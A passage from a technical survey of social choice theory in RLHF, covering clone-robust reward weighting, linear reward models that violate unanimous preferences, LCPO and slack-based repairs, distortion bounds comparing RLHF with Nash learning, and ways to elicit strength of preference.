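Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with answers at three corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If they add a near-copy of the answer at (1,1) at (0.9,1), the two have a combined weight of 0.42, while the weight of (0,0) falls to 0.34 and that of (1,0) to 0.24. The near-copy takes most of its weight from the answer it resembles, so comparisons of the other answers count almost as much as before.

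The proof for Borda count also applies to the weighted loss, except that the loss ranks answers by a weighted average of their win rates against each opponent, using the opponents' weights. In the second example, if C and C′ share the weight that C had alone, every answer's weighted win rate returns to its value before the copy was added, and C is first again.

Weighting does not restore A to first place in the example with the misspelled answer. If A has a weight of one half and B and B′ a quarter each, the weighted win rates are 0.55 for A, 0.575 for B and 0.325 for B′. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because Procaccia and colleagues assume that each annotator's utility changes gradually between similar answers and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under those assumptions, people would choose almost at random between near-identical answers. If annotators reliably notice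 small faults, B still raises its win rate by beating B′. In this example, A regains first place only if at least one voter in ten prefers the misspelled version.

To test the method on text, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They built one dataset of comparisons and a second with near-copies added. The standard reward model gave the highest average reward to descriptions about romance on the first dataset and to those about art on the second. With the weighted loss, the average rewards for the three subjects hardly changed between the datasets.

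This experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, in a setting chosen to show the problem. Procaccia and colleagues say it does not measure how common harmful clones are in practice, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not fall into such distinct groups. Their theory also assumes that annotators compare every pair of answers many times, but a generated answer usually appears in only one comparison. They suggest treating each group of similar answers as a single alternative, which would give more comparisons per alternative.

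Both the weights and the grouping require a measure of similarity. In the Paris experiment, a separate OpenAI model converted each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers representing the text, and the researchers measured the distances between these lists. They also had to choose the boundaries of the space. They used a high-dimensional cube in their main test, and other choices gave similar results.

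Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method replaces finding duplicates with deciding which answers count as close. That decision affects whose preferences matter. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose may have almost the same embedding, although one is safe and the other dangerous. The weighted loss would treat them as near-copies and give both less weight. An embedding that is highly sensitive to style might instead place formal and casual versions of the same answer far apart, so they would count as separate alternatives.

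## How a reward model can overrule a unanimous preference

The Borda result, which ensures that a Bradley-Terry fit respects unanimity, assumes that training can set each answer's reward independently. A real reward model computes every score from one set of parameters, so training can't raise the reward of one answer without changing the rewards of others. Halpern and colleagues point out that these shared parameters let the model score answers nobody has labeled, but can also break the guarantees of the underlying voting rule. The model can even score an answer that every annotator prefers below the alternative.

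### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues introduced a simplified setting for this problem, which they call linear social choice. A list of $d$ numbers, the feature vector $\phi(y)$, describes each answer $y$, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

$$r_\theta(y) = \langle \theta, \phi(y)\rangle = \theta_1\phi_1(y) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(y)$$

Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. Each annotator also has a private set of weights and ranks the answers by their weighted sums. This setting matches a reward model whose developer freezes the language model and trains only a final layer. Halpern and colleagues treat it as a convenient special case, because developers often train the rest of the network too.

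A linear reward can't produce every ranking. If length is the only feature, the reward can rank answers from shortest to longest or the reverse, but it can never put a medium-length answer first. With two features and ten answers, it can produce at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. Ge and colleagues call a ranking feasible if some choice of weights produces it without ties. They assume every annotator's ranking is feasible. A linear reward could therefore represent any one annotator's ranking perfectly, so any failure must come from combining annotators.

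Their theorem covers every rule that chooses the weights by minimizing a total loss of the form

$$\sum_{y \neq z} n_{y \succ z}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(z) - r_\theta(y)\big)$$

where $n_{y\succ z}$ is the number of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. The function $\ell$ must be convex and either never decrease or be strictly convex, and it must fall below $\ell(0)$ somewhere. The logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model qualifies, as do the hinge and exponential losses. For any such loss, there are answers and annotators for which the best linear reward ranks two answers against the wishes of every annotator. The theorem assumes complete rankings from everyone, so a shortage of labels is not the cause.

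### A small example

Suppose four answers to a prompt each have a helpfulness score and a safety score from 0 to 100. Two annotators care only about helpfulness and one cares only about safety. Answer A′ is a version of answer A that scores one point higher on both features, so all three annotators prefer A′ to A. They split two to one on every other pair.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Fitted reward if each answer has its own | Fitted linear reward |
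|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| A′ | 51 | 81 | 1.14 | −0.02 |
| B | 52 | 70 | 1.14 | 0.40 |
| C | 80 | 68 | 1.51 | 0.86 |

Both reward columns minimize the logistic loss on the same 18 labels, with A's reward set to zero. When each answer has its own reward, A′ ties with B and scores well above A, as the Borda count requires. The linear reward puts A′ last. It adds about 0.014 for each point of helpfulness and subtracts about 0.038 for each point of safety, although no annotator dislikes safety.

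The negative weight on safety comes from the disputed comparisons. For a two-to-one split taken alone, the logistic loss is lowest when the reward gap is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however far apart the two answers' features are. B is only 2 points more helpful than A but 10 points less safe. To give B a lead of 0.69 through helpfulness alone, each point of helpfulness would have to add about 0.35 to the reward. C's reward would then exceed A's by more than 10, and the loss would be very high because one annotator in three prefers A to C. A negative weight on safety raises B's reward relative to A's by 10 times the size of the weight and C's by 12 times, so both leads can be close to 0.69.

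The three labels that favor A′ over A push the weights the other way, but only weakly. The two answers differ by only one point on each feature, so even a large change in the weights barely changes the gap between their rewards, while it greatly changes their gaps to B and C. Weights that gave A′ and A equal rewards would raise the total loss by only about a quarter of one percent. The fitting procedure still doesn't select them, because it minimizes the total loss and nothing in that loss requires the model to match a unanimous preference.

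A gap of 0.02 between two nearly identical answers would hardly matter to users. The weights matter more, because the reward model also applies them to answers that were not in its training data. A new answer with 60 points for helpfulness and 90 for safety is 10 points better than A on each feature, yet its reward is 0.24 lower. If the starting model gave the two equally often, a policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ would give A about 11 times as often as the new answer.

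Ge and colleagues prove the general theorem with near-copies too. They arrange three answers on which two groups disagree completely, find the best-fitting weights, and add a copy of each answer. One copy is shifted slightly from its original in a direction that both groups like and those weights penalize. If the shift is small enough, the extra comparisons hardly change the weights.

### Majority consistency and a Copeland-based rule

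The second property in the theorem is pairwise majority consistency. A rule has this property if it always returns the ranking that orders every two answers as a majority does, whenever such a ranking exists and is feasible. In the example, the majority ranking is C, B, A′, A, which is feasible because two annotators hold it, but the fitted linear reward gives C, B, A, A′. Free rewards don't satisfy the property either, since the Borda count can differ from a consistent majority ranking.

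One repair is to replace the individual labels for each pair with the majority's choice, as some developers already do. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores majority consistency in the linear setting for practically any loss that never decreases. They also show that it can't restore unanimity, because every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair violates unanimity for some group of annotators.

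The proof uses nine answers, four features and five voters. Eight of the answers have a single nonzero feature, equal to 1 or −1. The ninth has the value 0.2 on all four features, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Its reward is one fifth of the sum of the four weights, so it is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight answers always has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight, so some answer must outrank the majority's favorite, whatever the weights. For each answer that a rule might rank above the favorite, Ge and colleagues construct five rankings that produce the same majorities but in which all five voters prefer the favorite to that answer. The rule can't avoid overruling them because it doesn't distinguish a 3-to-2 majority from a 5-to-0 majority.

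Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO), therefore also records which preferences are unanimous. It builds a ranking from the top down, trying the remaining answers for each position in order of their Copeland scores, highest first. It accepts the first answer that some set of weights can place there while preserving the positions already filled and every unanimous preference. In the small example, the Copeland scores are 3 for C, 2 for B, 1 for A′ and 0 for A. All four answers can be placed in that order, so LCPO returns the majority ranking.

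LCPO satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks an answer first if more than half of the annotators do, and a first-place answer stays first if an annotator moves it up. Like Bradley-Terry fitting, it fails separability when two datasets are combined.

Each test of an answer is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Four answers need at most 10 tests, but 2,000 answers could need about two million. The rule also needs more labels than developers usually collect. For every pair of answers, it requires data on which one the majority prefers and whether anyone dissents, though it does not require complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this from a sample of annotators or from a model of each annotator. Small samples make unanimity look more common than it is. If 90 percent of people prefer one answer, five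 randomly chosen annotators will all agree on it 59 percent of the time, and LCPO would then treat the preference as an absolute constraint.

LCPO ranks the answers but doesn't determine the gaps between their rewards, and many different weights can produce the same ranking. The trained policy's probabilities depend on those gaps, so a developer who uses LCPO would need another principle to choose among the weights.

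Rawat compared LCPO with a linear Bradley-Terry fit in a simulation based on the six-answer construction. Sixty percent of the simulated annotators rank answers by the sum of the two features, and the other 40 percent prefer a low value of the first. Rawat increased the sideways shift of one copy because one group would have disliked the copy in the published proof. The theorem still holds after this correction. Rawat varied the number of noisy comparisons per pair from 5 to 2,000 and ran 30 random repetitions at each size.

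| Rule, at 2,000 comparisons per pair | Runs violating unanimity | Runs violating majority consistency | Worst-off group's utility from the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 100% | 100% | −2 |
| LCPO | 0% | 0% | −2 |

The Bradley-Terry violations became more frequent as the data grew, because noise in the smaller datasets had sometimes produced the right order by chance. LCPO never violated unanimity because it enforces it by construction, and its majority violations disappeared by 100 comparisons per pair.

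The last column limits what can be concluded from the others, because satisfying the axioms didn't help the worst-off group in this test. Both rules most often put the same answer first, and that answer gave the 40 percent group a utility of −2. The rules disagreed about two nearly identical answers, whose features differ by 0.01 and 0.02, and a policy would favor neither.

### Larger models and better data

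Replacing the theorem's linear reward model with a more flexible one does not necessarily prevent it from overruling a unanimous preference. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) keep the annotators linear and prove that unanimity and majority consistency can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Unanimity can also fail if the reward is a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, given suitable limits on its parameters. Two features and three annotators are enough in each case.

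For polynomials of degree $k$, Hollender and Kraiczy's construction uses $k(k+1)+2$ answers, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. The disputed comparisons among these answers determine the polynomial. Hollender and Kraiczy then improve one answer slightly in a direction that the polynomial penalizes. A more flexible model needs a larger set of answers before it fails, but such a set exists for each fixed model. By contrast, with two features and three answers that do not lie on a line, a linear reward can produce any gaps between the answers' rewards, so a Bradley-Terry fit that reaches its minimum respects unanimity.

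Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure by comparing the size of the weights to a budget. Disagreement keeps the weights small, because large weights produce large reward gaps and any gap on a disputed pair goes against some annotator's preference. The fit then divides the limited weight mainly according to comparisons between answers with very different features, or in directions that occur often. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a limit on the weights can cause the failure even with one annotator. In their example, the annotator's weights are 0.5 and 1, and three answers have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), so the annotator ranks the first answer highest and the third above the second. If the weight vector must have length 1, the fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because that widens the large gap between the first answer and the others, and the third answer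 falls below the second.

If the cause lies in which comparisons the dataset contains, a developer could change the dataset instead of the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards respect unanimity, under suitable assumptions, when the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. For the Bradley-Terry loss, this follows from symmetry. Only the annotators' weights distinguish one direction from another, so the fitted weights must point along the average of the annotators' directions. If every annotator prefers one answer to another, a reward based on that average also ranks it higher. In the small example, such data would give both features positive weights, with helpfulness counting twice as much as safety.

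Unlike LCPO's, this guarantee also covers answers outside the dataset. Majority consistency can still fail because the average direction may not agree with the majority. The condition is also an idealization, because features of language model answers vary together (longer answers tend to be more detailed, for example) and a developer can't collect comparisons that evenly fill a space of several thousand dimensions. Hollender and Kraiczy present the result as a reason to study how to select and reweight comparisons rather than as a finished method.

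*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the model's internal representation, or embedding, gives two different answers the same features and therefore the same reward. The agreement cost arises when no single score can fit the remaining pooled preferences, as in a Condorcet cycle. A more detailed embedding reduces the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost by exposing cycles that a coarser embedding hid.

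The paper illustrates this with three answers in a cycle, each preferred to the next by two thirds of annotators. If the embedding can't distinguish the first answer from the third, the pooled preferences look evenly balanced, and all of the avoidable loss is embedding loss. A finer embedding separates the three answers, but the best available rewards are still equal because the cycle is symmetrical. The avoidable loss is unchanged, at about 0.057 per comparison of two different answers, but all of it is now agreement cost.

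The trade-off is easy to overstate. If a finer embedding keeps all the old distinctions, a flexible reward model can still fit any reward it could fit before, so the best achievable loss on the full population can't increase. The paper nevertheless reports that total avoidable loss was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size, in tests on synthetic data and on preferences over jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. Limited data or restrictions on the fitted reward could produce that pattern. A finer embedding more clearly helps with unanimous preferences. When annotators are consistent, these preferences never form a cycle, so a single score can respect them all once the embedding distinguishes the answers, but majority preferences can conflict with one another however good the embedding is.

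### The cost of imposing the axioms

Instead of changing the model or the data, a developer could require the reward to satisfy the axioms and measure how far it must depart from a linear function. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, do this by giving each answer $y$ its own correction $\varepsilon_y$, which they call slack:

$$r(y) = \langle\theta,\phi(y)\rangle + \varepsilon_y$$

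A linear program finds the weights and corrections that minimize the total correction, $\sum_y|\varepsilon_y|$, while making every unanimous preference and every majority preference hold by at least a chosen margin. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise larger weights could make the margin easier to meet. If the majorities form cycles, the method drops enough majority preferences to break them but keeps all the unanimous ones. A solution always exists, whereas LCPO returns nothing if no linear reward respects every unanimous preference, which can happen when annotators' own rankings are not linear.

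For $m$ answers, the total slack never needs to exceed $m^2/4$ times the margin, because a developer could ignore the features and space the answers evenly with corrections alone. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct cases that require about half that much, so in the worst case a linear model reduces the total slack by at most about half.

An unseen answer has no slack to correct its score, so the reward model must score new text with the weights alone, and the weights with the smallest slack are not always the most accurate. In one example from Nasipuri and colleagues, a single annotator ranks four answers that have one feature, with values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The annotator's ranking is −1, −2, 60, −3. Minimizing slack selects a small negative weight, which reverses four of the six preferences, while any positive weight reverses only two. They therefore add a penalty for each preference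 that the linear part fails to satisfy by the full margin. Raising the penalty tends to reverse fewer preferences but increase slack.

### How often it happens

All the theorems above are proved with answers chosen to cause a failure, so they show only that failures exist. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and did not set out to outperform existing training methods. A developer may reasonably ask whether ordinary data ever resemble these constructions, and whether annotators are unanimous often enough for the failures to matter.

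Hollender and Kraiczy concede that unanimity becomes unlikely with many annotators, but they think the axiom is more relevant when the voters are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. If one answer is both more helpful and less toxic than another, a reward model trained on those two principles should not score it lower. Halpern and colleagues argue that a method that ignores even a unanimous preference ignores the strongest possible signal of consensus, and that every standard voting rule satisfies the axiom.

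Nasipuri and colleagues measured reversals of real preferences using data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. Five people ranked four of these statements on each question. The researchers sampled 500 questions at a time and represented each statement by 768 features from a general-purpose sentence encoder. The table shows how often the linear part of each reward reversed the recorded preferences.

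| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack plus penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

These percentages imply that about a quarter of the preferences were unanimous, compared with 6 percent if the five people had ranked at random. Across 500 questions with six pairs of statements each, the Bradley-Terry reward reversed roughly 17 of about 750 unanimous preferences. It reversed other majority preferences ten times as often. One likely reason is that the logistic loss is lowest when the rewards are far apart for unanimous pairs and close together for divided ones, so an error of the same size is more likely to reverse a divided pair.

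The advantage of the two new methods is less certain than it looks, because Nasipuri and colleagues measured the percentages on the same preferences they used to fit the rewards. Ranking four statements on each of 500 questions takes 1,500 inequalities, and a linear function with 768 weights can typically satisfy about that many random inequalities. The low percentages might therefore reflect memorization, and only a test on new questions could show whether the rewards had captured anything people have in common.

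The sentence encoder also differs from a production reward model, whose whole network is usually trained on the preference data. This gives the production model more freedom to separate answers, but it has to fit many more of them. With several thousand features, a model can assign effectively any rewards to a handful of answers to a single prompt. The restriction on which rewards it can assign matters when the same parameters must fit tens of thousands of comparisons from different prompts, as in the 2020 dataset of Reddit summaries.

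Zhang and colleagues found that reward models fail to distinguish unanimous comparisons from divided ones, but this finding concerns the size of the reward gap, not which answer scores higher. A developer with several labels per comparison could measure the latter by counting how often the reward model gives the lower score to an answer that every annotator preferred. The count should use held-out comparisons and separate near-copies from answers that differ in substance, since reversing two paraphrases does little harm.

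## What comparisons leave out: strength of preference and sincerity

A preference label records which answer an annotator chose, but not how much the choice mattered to the annotator or whether the annotator was sincere. Neither collecting more labels of the same kind nor using a more flexible reward model provides this missing information.

### Why win rates do not reveal average welfare

Suppose a developer wants to give the answer that makes people best off on average, and has to choose between answers Y and Z. Seventy percent of people gain 1 unit of utility from getting Y instead of Z, and 30 percent lose 3 units. The units are log-odds, so a person who gains $g$ chooses Y with probability $\sigma(g)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Y's share of the comparisons is

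$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-3) \approx 0.512 + 0.014 = 0.526$$

Y wins 52.6 percent of comparisons, so a fitted reward model scores it higher. But choosing Y lowers average utility by 0.2 (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2). If everyone instead gained about 0.1 from Y, it would still win 52.6 percent of comparisons, but choosing it would raise average utility. Win rates therefore do not identify average welfare, and no method that uses only win rates can choose correctly in both cases.

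Information about strength of preference is lost because the logistic curve flattens. A person with a preference of strength 1 chooses the favored answer 73 percent of the time, and a person with a preference three times as strong does so 95 percent of the time. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same ambiguity arises whenever the function that links utility gaps to choices is not a straight line. The ambiguity is worst when people never make mistakes, because Y would then win 70 percent of comparisons however much utility the other 30 percent of people lost.

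Collecting labels from more people only makes the estimate of 52.6 percent more precise. Collecting many labels from each person would help, because someone who loses 3 units would choose Y about 5 percent of the time, and someone who gains 1 unit would choose it 73 percent of the time. Fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's labels could then recover their utilities, up to a constant. But datasets usually do not identify annotators, and most comparisons have only one label.

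This reasoning treats one person's unit of utility as equal to another's, which Arrow refused to do. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) defends adding utilities with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem shows that if collective preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and rank two prospects equally whenever every individual is indifferent between them, then collective utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. It doesn't determine the weights. The Bradley-Terry model in effect sets them by error rates, since it treats two people's preferences as equally strong if they contradict themselves equally often, so a careless annotator would appear to care less than a careful one.

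### How much welfare a rule can lose

A rule that can't find the best answer may still find a good one. Distortion measures how far short it can fall. If $W(\pi)$ is the average utility that people get from policy $\pi$, the distortion of a rule is the largest possible value of

$$\frac{\max_{\pi'} W(\pi')}{W(\pi)}$$

over all populations, where $\pi$ is the policy that the rule chooses from their comparisons. A distortion of 2 guarantees at least half of the achievable average utility. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure for elections in 2006, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied it to RLHF.

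In their model, each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1. A person who values answer $y$ at $u(y)$ and answer $z$ at $u(z)$ chooses $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y)-u(z))\big)$$

The number $\eta$ is the inverse temperature, which sets how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. At $\eta = 0$ every choice is a coin flip. At $\eta = 4.6$, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the worthless one 1 percent of the time. (Gölz and colleagues write $\beta$ for this parameter, which has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in RLHF's training objective.)

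The opening example fits this scale with $\eta = 3$. The 70 percent who prefer Y assign it a utility of one third and Z a utility of 0, while the other 30 percent assign 0 to Y and 1 to Z. Average utility is 0.23 for Y and 0.30 for Z, so a rule that chooses Y for its win rate gives an average utility lower than Z's by a factor of 1.29.

Other populations are worse, and Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid them all. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many alternatives, every rule has a distortion of at least

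$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Their proof uses a minority that cares intensely about one answer. Take $\eta = 4.6$ and suppose that 18.7 percent of people value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every head-to-head contest is then an even split. A's average utility is 0.187 and that of every other answer is 0.081, but the data contain nothing that distinguishes A from the rest. A rule can only guess, and with many answers it will almost always guess wrong.

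If each person makes several comparisons, an elaborate rule might find A by examining which choices the same people make. The lower bound still holds for any rule that is no more likely than a random draw to pick a Condorcet loser, an answer that loses to every other answer by majority. Borda count and maximal lotteries both have this property.

Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF selects the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion in this case is at most $D(\eta)^2$ and, for large $\eta$, at least about $\eta$, which is twice the unavoidable amount. The next table applies these bounds to people of different reliability.

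| Chance of choosing a worthless answer over an ideal one | $\eta$ | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably because, in this model, mistakes reveal the strength of a preference. When $\eta$ is small, the logistic curve is almost straight over the whole range of utilities, so win rates are nearly proportional to average utility gaps. When people never err, a label doesn't show how strong a preference is, and Borda count has infinite distortion. However, a developer needs more labels to measure the win rates when the labels are noisy, which the table doesn't account for.

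Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to hold its own in comparisons against every other policy, achieves exactly $D(\eta)$. The proof is short. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. Its average slope between 0 and $\eta$ is $\ell = (\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$. These two slopes limit how far a win rate can differ from the utilities behind it. If $\pi$ is the Nash policy and $\pi^*$ is the best policy available, then

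$$P(\pi \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,\big(\tfrac14\,W(\pi) - \ell\,W(\pi^*)\big)$$

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any available policy, including $\pi^*$, so the left side is not negative. Therefore $W(\pi^*)/W(\pi)$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals $D(\eta)$. The square comes from the proof for Borda count, which has to use the inequality twice because Borda compares the chosen answer with the best one only through their records against other opponents.

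### What the drift penalty changes

In practice, RLHF keeps the policy close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare each method with the best policy that stays within the same distance of that model. Under this limit, the Nash guarantee remains $D(\eta)$ for any starting model and any way of choosing which answers to compare. They also construct cases where the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with $\eta$. The same holds for direct preference optimization, which is equivalent to RLHF in their theoretical model.

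Their construction has three answers, A, B and C, and a dataset in which almost every comparison involves C. Most people value C at 1, A at $1/\eta$ and B at 0. A small minority values B at 1 and the other two at 0. With $\eta = 4.6$ and a minority of 5 percent, A beats C in 5.0 percent of comparisons and B beats C in 5.9 percent, because the minority's strong preference for B outweighs the majority's mild preference for A. The fitted reward is therefore higher for B than for A, although A's average utility is 0.21 and B's is 0.05.

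C has the highest reward and is best for people on average, so the mistake about A and B would do no harm if the policy could move to C. But suppose the starting model gives A and B each about half the time and almost never gives C. Training can't make C common within the drift limit, so it shifts the policy towards B, which is about four times worse than A. With $\eta = 10$, a minority of 0.03 percent is enough to cause the mistake, and B is more than 300 times worse than A.

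If the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each comparison independently, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large at any value of $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues think this may be a problem for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to its users' comparisons, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often. Its users also bring different tasks, so the top-ranked model need not be the most useful on average.

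| Method | Distortion without a drift limit | Distortion with a drift limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and direct preference optimization | Between about $\eta$ and $D(\eta)^2$ | At least exponential in $\eta$ in the worst case |
| Nash learning | $D(\eta)$ | $D(\eta)$ |
| Any rule, with one comparison per person | At least $D(\eta)$ | At least $D(\eta)$ |

Gölz and colleagues say that the exponential result depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. They left open what happens when the two distributions are the same. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered that question in favor of RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

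Oko and colleagues make two changes. They clip the rewards, so that no answer can have an extreme score, and they measure the mismatch with a number $B$, which limits the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If no answer is more than 20 times as likely in one distribution as in the other, $B$ is about 3. They find that distortion grows in proportion to $\eta B$ over a representative range of penalty strengths, apart from logarithmic factors. When the distributions match, it grows only in proportion to $\eta$, the best possible rate up to a constant.

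The two papers are therefore consistent. In the three-answer construction, C is very common in the dataset, but the starting model hardly ever produces it, so $B$ is very large. A developer who samples both answers in each comparison from the starting model avoids this mismatch, while training on a public dataset of other models' answers may create a considerable one. The paper's lay summary concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF fail, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

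Nash learning still has the better constant and does not require an assumption about the mismatch, but its advantage is smaller than the 2025 paper alone suggests. All of these bounds describe the worst possible population and treat each prompt separately, so they leave out errors in generalizing from one prompt to another. They do not estimate how much welfare any existing chatbot loses.

A good average also does not protect any particular group. A policy can achieve the highest possible average utility while a fifth of people get nothing from it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether similar guarantees can hold for groups within the population.

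### Two questions per person

Some developers may care about how evenly utility is spread as well as about its average. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer that is worth 2 to everyone and another that is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, favors the equal answer, since for two people 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. (It shares only a name with Nash learning.)

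One comparison per person can't support this choice. Half of the people prefer each answer, so each answer wins 50 percent of the time, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Asking each person twice would reveal the division. If the two choices are independent and utilities are in log-odds units, indifferent people would repeat their first choice 50 percent of the time, and people in the divided group would repeat theirs about 61 percent of the time.

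Even then, the developer would not know which answer was worth more to some people than to others. Labels depend only on the gap between the two answers' utilities for each person, and those gaps would be the same if the first answer were worth 3 to some people and 1 to others, and the second were worth 2 to everyone. Pursuing an egalitarian aim requires information about levels of utility, so the developer must either compare both answers with something that everyone values equally or assume a particular form for people's utilities.

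In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) return to the weighted features of linear social choice and add two assumptions. Each person's vector of weights has length 1, and for any chosen direction, the developer can find a pair of answers whose features differ in that direction. They prove that one comparison per person is then enough to find an answer with nearly the highest average utility, and that the number of people required grows only polynomially with the number of features and the desired accuracy.

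A symmetry argument shows why this is possible. Each person compares two answers whose features differ in a random direction, and we record the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one. For a person with given weights, the recorded directions average to a multiple of those weights, because the components perpendicular to them cancel. The multiple is the same for everyone, so the average over the population points in the direction of the average weights.

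This seems to contradict the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues, who also allow one comparison per person. The results differ mostly because this one assumes that every weight vector has length 1, so nobody's preferences can be stronger overall than anyone else's, and the developer doesn't have to discover who cares more. In the lower-bound example, 18.7 percent of people care ten times as much as everyone else. Comparisons provide no evidence for the length assumption, so it is best understood as a decision to give each person equal influence.

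One comparison per person isn't enough to reveal inequality, even in the linear setting. For example, half of one population might want longer answers and half shorter ones, while nobody cares about formality. A second population might be evenly split over formality, while nobody cares about length. Any comparison would divide both populations evenly, so the labels would look the same. But an egalitarian developer would avoid extremes of length for the first population and extremes of formality for the second.

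A developer can distinguish these populations by asking each person two questions, one offering a longer answer that is slightly more formal and the other a longer answer that is slightly less formal. People in the population divided over length choose the longer answer either both times or neither time, while those in the population divided over formality choose it once. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights. A developer can then optimize other aims, such as average utility minus a multiple of its standard deviation, or choose a set of answers that together serve different people.

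Researchers have shown that one graded comparison, in which people also indicate whether their preference is strong, works as well as two plain ones. Many preference datasets already contain such grades, but developers commonly discard them before training. Using the grades would require every annotator to mean the same thing by "strong".

Other research reaches similar conclusions under different assumptions. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and colleagues studied linear utilities with Bradley-Terry choices, and also found that one comparison per person is not enough for egalitarian aims but two are enough under mild conditions. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed that asking people to choose the best of three answers can identify essentially everything about the population. Each such choice provides two linked comparisons, because the same person prefers the chosen answer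 to both of the others.

Some early RLHF data contained more information than the training method needed. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several answers at a time, but the loss treated each pair separately and did not depend on which choices came from the same person.

### Response times

Developers could also learn about strength of preference from how long annotators take to choose, without asking more questions. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to estimate average utility from anonymous annotators who each make a single choice.

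They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of choice in psychology. While a person considers two answers, the balance of evidence moves randomly but drifts towards the answer the person prefers, at a speed $v$ equal to the utility gap. The person decides when the balance reaches $b$ in favor of either answer. The probability of choosing the first answer is $\sigma(2bv)$, so the model agrees with Bradley-Terry if one ignores the time taken.

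In the opening example, with $b = 1/2$, the people who gain 1 from Y take 0.23 units of time on average and those who lose 3 take 0.15. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight $w_b(t)$ for a choice that took time $t$. It is large for fast choices and close to zero for slow ones. If $z_i$ is +1 when annotator $i$ chooses Y and −1 when the annotator chooses Z, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,w_b(t_i)$$

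For every value of $v$, the average of $z\,w_b(t)$ is exactly $v$. The estimate therefore approaches the true average gap in any population. In the example, that gap is −0.2, even though Y wins most of the comparisons. The developer can estimate $b$ from the same data, mainly from the fastest responses, although the guaranteed improvement with more labels is slow.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on an existing dataset of choices between payments at different times. It did about as well as a version given the true $b$, while estimates from choices alone settled at a biased value. Neither test involved people reading a chatbot's answers, which would take up much of the response time. Echenique and colleagues discuss a correction for time spent on things other than deciding, but a developer would still have to work out whether a response was slow because the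 person took long to decide or because the answer was long.

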